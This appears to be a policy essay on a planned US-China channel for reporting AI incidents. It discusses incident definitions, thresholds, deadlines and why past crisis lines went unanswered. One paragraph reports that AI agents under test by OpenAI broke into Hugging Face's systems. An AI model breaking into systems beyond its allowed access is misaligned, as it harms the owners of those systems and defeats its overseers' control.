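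The weakest version meets the first two of the four conditions because it requires neither military to give up anything it would miss. The strongest version fails the second because generals in both countries would be reluctant to put a person back into every step. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. The United States has similar plans. On 30 September its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

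Experts working unofficially had already been studying what human control might mean in practice. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September, Sisson and Jiang give an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Starting from uses is sensible because two governments can more easily agree that a person must do a particular task, such as authorising an attack on a nuclear command post, than agree on how much human involvement is enough in general. A rival still could not watch the person do the task, but a commander would at least know what such a rule prohibited, which none of Bessent's three versions makes clear.

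### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The United States and China have held at least one round of the dialogue, if the New York talks of 20 September count. Both governments treated those talks as the first exchange when they promised a "next" one. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the second round would take place on 27 November and that the two countries were preparing for it through their trade consultations. It is unclear from public reports whether that meeting took place.

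There is no sign yet that the channel works. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA noted that he did not say whether the line was operational. Neither government has described a test message, though one would be easy to announce.

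Bessent's wording has also shifted, from "national security incidents" in September to "serious" ones in November. The written lists use only "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", and UDN describes a channel for major emergencies. These phrases would give an official little help in deciding whether to send a message.

### Defining an incident

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Stealing a model seriously harms its owner, but nobody is likely to mistake the theft for the start of a war. If the channel exists to prevent unwanted conflict, a reasonable first definition of an AI incident would be an event in which software acts without a person's approval and affects the other country's forces, territory or essential services.

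An American surveillance drone might stray into Chinese airspace because its navigation software has failed. The definition would cover this, since nobody approved the change of course. But if a remote pilot had misread a map, it would not be an AI incident, and a Chinese officer watching on radar could not tell the difference. The Americans might not know either until they had examined the data. If they waited to find the cause before reporting the incident, the message would come too late to calm anyone. It would be better to report any uncrewed craft that strays, whatever the reason, and explain the cause later. The drone would also fall under the military memorandum, so the two governments would need to settle which channel to use first. Otherwise each side might assume the message had gone through the other channel.

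An automated cyber response is a harder case. Suppose an American power company's program strikes back at an attacker and disables a server in Shanghai that turns out to run a hospital's records. This meets the definition of an incident, because the program acted on its own and harmed an essential service. The company may not realise for hours what its program has done. Once the American government finds out, notifying China would help its investigators, who might otherwise suspect a military operation. But a notice would also reveal that the power company had been attacked and roughly how its defences reacted, so the government might stay silent and hope that nobody traced the damage.

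In the remaining case, which involved no military forces, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Because Hugging Face is not Chinese, the definition would not have required a message to Beijing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could show that it was not attacking on purpose. The definition would cover that situation because it does not mention who owns the software. It would have to stay that broad, since a channel limited to military systems would miss an incident that the victim could easily mistake for a military attack.

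Yet the definition would exclude the closest call so far, the case of the chatbot and the Chinese ship, because people prepared the boarding themselves and no software acted without approval. If the boarding had gone ahead, the most useful message to Beijing would have been that it was based on a mistake, but an official who followed the definition would have had no reason to send that message.

A better definition might cover any event in which the action or false output of an AI system or uncrewed craft led to something that the other government could reasonably mistake for a deliberate hostile act. This would include the stray drone, the disabled server and the ship, but not the stolen model or most market crashes. The sender would have to guess what a foreign government will find alarming, which officials often do badly, so the text would need a list of agreed examples. Liao complains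 that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. The two sides could write some together, beginning with the ship.

### Threshold, people and deadlines

A reporting threshold keeps the channel from filling up with minor notices. Security programs block hostile connections constantly, and a duty officer who receives forty notices a shift will soon stop reading them carefully. Germany's complaint about repeated requests through the UN directory shows how a rival can also flood a channel on purpose. But a threshold that requires proven damage would exclude near misses, which let governments learn with the least harm. The two governments could require notice when an event reaches the other country's armed forces, crosses its borders or interrupts an essential service, and discuss minor events at a regular meeting.

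Each country also needs to name an office that is staffed around the clock. Bessent and He have led the dialogue, but neither the US Treasury nor a Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade commands military forces. They could still supervise the channel without operating it, since both have direct access to their presidents and have kept talking through a trade war. The State Department already has a round-the-clock centre that handles missile notices with Russia, and it could take on this task too. China would have to choose an office that can quickly reach the defence ministry, the internet regulator and the leadership. The duty officer there would need advance permission to acknowledge a message without consulting anyone.

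The time limit should have two parts, one for a first notice and a longer one for an explanation, because the other side will be alarmed before the facts are known. Suppose an American uncrewed vessel loses contact with its operators near a Chinese naval exercise. Within an hour of noticing, the American office might send a message that gives the vessel's last position and heading, says that it is unarmed and that nobody ordered its present course, and promises another message in two hours. The Chinese office would confirm receipt within minutes. An explanation of the fault could follow days later. If the first message comes as late as India's did after its stray missile in 2022, the other side will already have formed its own view of what happened.

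A government cannot report an event within an hour if the firm involved has not told it. The deadline would therefore have to run from when the government learns of the event, and a separate domestic rule would have to make firms report quickly. China could impose such a rule more easily than the United States. American firms might also worry that reporting to their government would reveal their trade secrets to China. The first message does not need to include trade secrets, since a receiving officer wants to know where the software came from and whether somebody is stopping it.

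Finally, the rules should specify what a government admits by sending a notice. If a notice counts as a confession, lawyers in both capitals will advise their governments to wait. The states of the Americas have agreed not to treat a call about a cyber incident as an accusation, and a similar rule could prevent a notice from being treated as a confession. The sender would confirm that it knows of an event and believes the event may have come from its territory or forces. It would not concede fault or be excused from paying for damage.

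A government could abuse this by ordering an intrusion and then promptly blaming it on runaway software. As with autonomous vessels, the excuse would become less believable if the supposed accidents kept benefiting that government.

The channel meets the four conditions better than the promises about human control do. Both governments would lose from a war over a malfunction. Using the channel would require them to give up some secrecy, but no weapons or operations. Neither could see every incident inside the other country, but incidents that fit the definition would reach its own forces or hospitals, so it would often notice if the other failed to report one. The channel is weakest on the fourth condition, because the software that causes an incident may belong to a company or hacker the government doesn't control. In that case, the most the government can honestly offer is to say so quickly.

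### Would anyone answer?

American officials have often failed to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. After the collision near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would take a call. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the crisis line, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing refused Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to China's defence minister.

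These failures had different causes. In 2023 the refusal was deliberate, since the Chinese defence ministry said publicly that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That fits Shugart's view that China treats crisis lines as a reward for good behaviour. China also suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 to punish the United States for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The silence in 2001 may have had more to do with officials being afraid to say anything until the leadership had met. A duty officer with authority to acknowledge messages would help with that kind of silence, but not with a deliberate refusal.

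China's military does sometimes answer American calls. On 30 October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack, and told him that none was coming. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob stormed the US Capitol. Milley had dealt with Li before, and Li had something to gain from listening. US-China relations were poor at the time, so the calls are further evidence that friendly relations are helpful but not essential.

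The record is stronger evidence against telephone hotlines than against written notices. A minister who accepts a call after a clash may appear to be giving way, and may have to respond to an accusation without instructions. An office that receives a notice only has to read it, so China could learn that the drone was unarmed even if it refused to discuss the matter. Bessent's term "notification" is therefore more promising than the press's term "hotline". However, only an acknowledgement would tell the sender that someone had read the message before a Chinese pilot opened fire.

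Regular use would also help, because officers who exchange complaints every year and a channel that carries a test message every week are harder to ignore than a line used only when something has gone wrong. The two militaries held their annual talks on air and sea encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, after a working meeting in Hawaii in May. China could still cut off contact, as it did in 2022, but it would then lose the American notices it receives. That loss would matter more if the notices had already proved accurate.

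### Trump's lead and China's suspicions

The day after the September announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI and that he did not intend to share what it knew. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He added that China wanted to stop American progress.

This is a fair objection to some of Bessent's November proposals, especially the plan to exchange the best methods for testing advanced models before release. A better test can show a rival how to build a better model. It is a weak objection to the incident channel, because a message about a lost drone does not reveal how the drone's software works. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the AFP news agency that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If so, his support could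 weaken as Chinese companies catch up.

Many in China see a different trap in the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would go on to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development for safety as "fear-mongering". The ministry also says that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI and that dialogue with the US is one channel among others (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

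China's suspicion is understandable. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks. This suits Washington, which can discuss safety while tightening the controls separately. But China could accept the incident channel without accepting any limit on its models. Its concern applies more strongly to shared testing standards, because a country that helps write a test can later cite a poor result to keep out a competitor's products.

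Each government is therefore worried about something larger than the channel. That may be why the one sentence about the channel stayed in both lists while the leaders argued about everything around it. A dispute over chips could also end the channel, which is more likely while trade officials handle both.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI without signing an agreement. There are good reasons for this. AI changes quickly, so an agreement written in 2026 may describe systems that nobody uses by 2028. Courts, journalists and Congress would notice if the American government broke its word, while China's leaders face much less scrutiny at home. China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets but did not keep that promise for long. Officials who are not drafting an agreement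 can also ask each other questions without worrying that every answer will become a concession.

The argument is strongest against broad pledges. If Bessent's understanding on "major military actions" were signed, Washington would have a vague promise from China that it could not check, and Beijing could quote the phrase whenever an American drone fired on a target. The two countries can discuss what they mean by human control for years before a signed agreement would add anything.

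An unwritten arrangement works less well for the channel. Duty officers who have never met need to know in advance which events to report and how soon to answer, and they can't learn that from a conversation between Bessent and He. An unwritten arrangement also depends on the people who made it. The dialogue that Biden and Xi began in 2023 produced one meeting in Geneva, and Trump's officials had to start again two years later.

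A short written procedure would avoid most of R Street's objections. It would not have to be a treaty, limit any model or be permanent, and the two governments could revise its list of examples each year. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is voluntary, but captains still know from it which signal to send. The governments could start with a six-month trial of test messages and notices about stray drones, before either decided whether to extend the procedure to software run by private companies.
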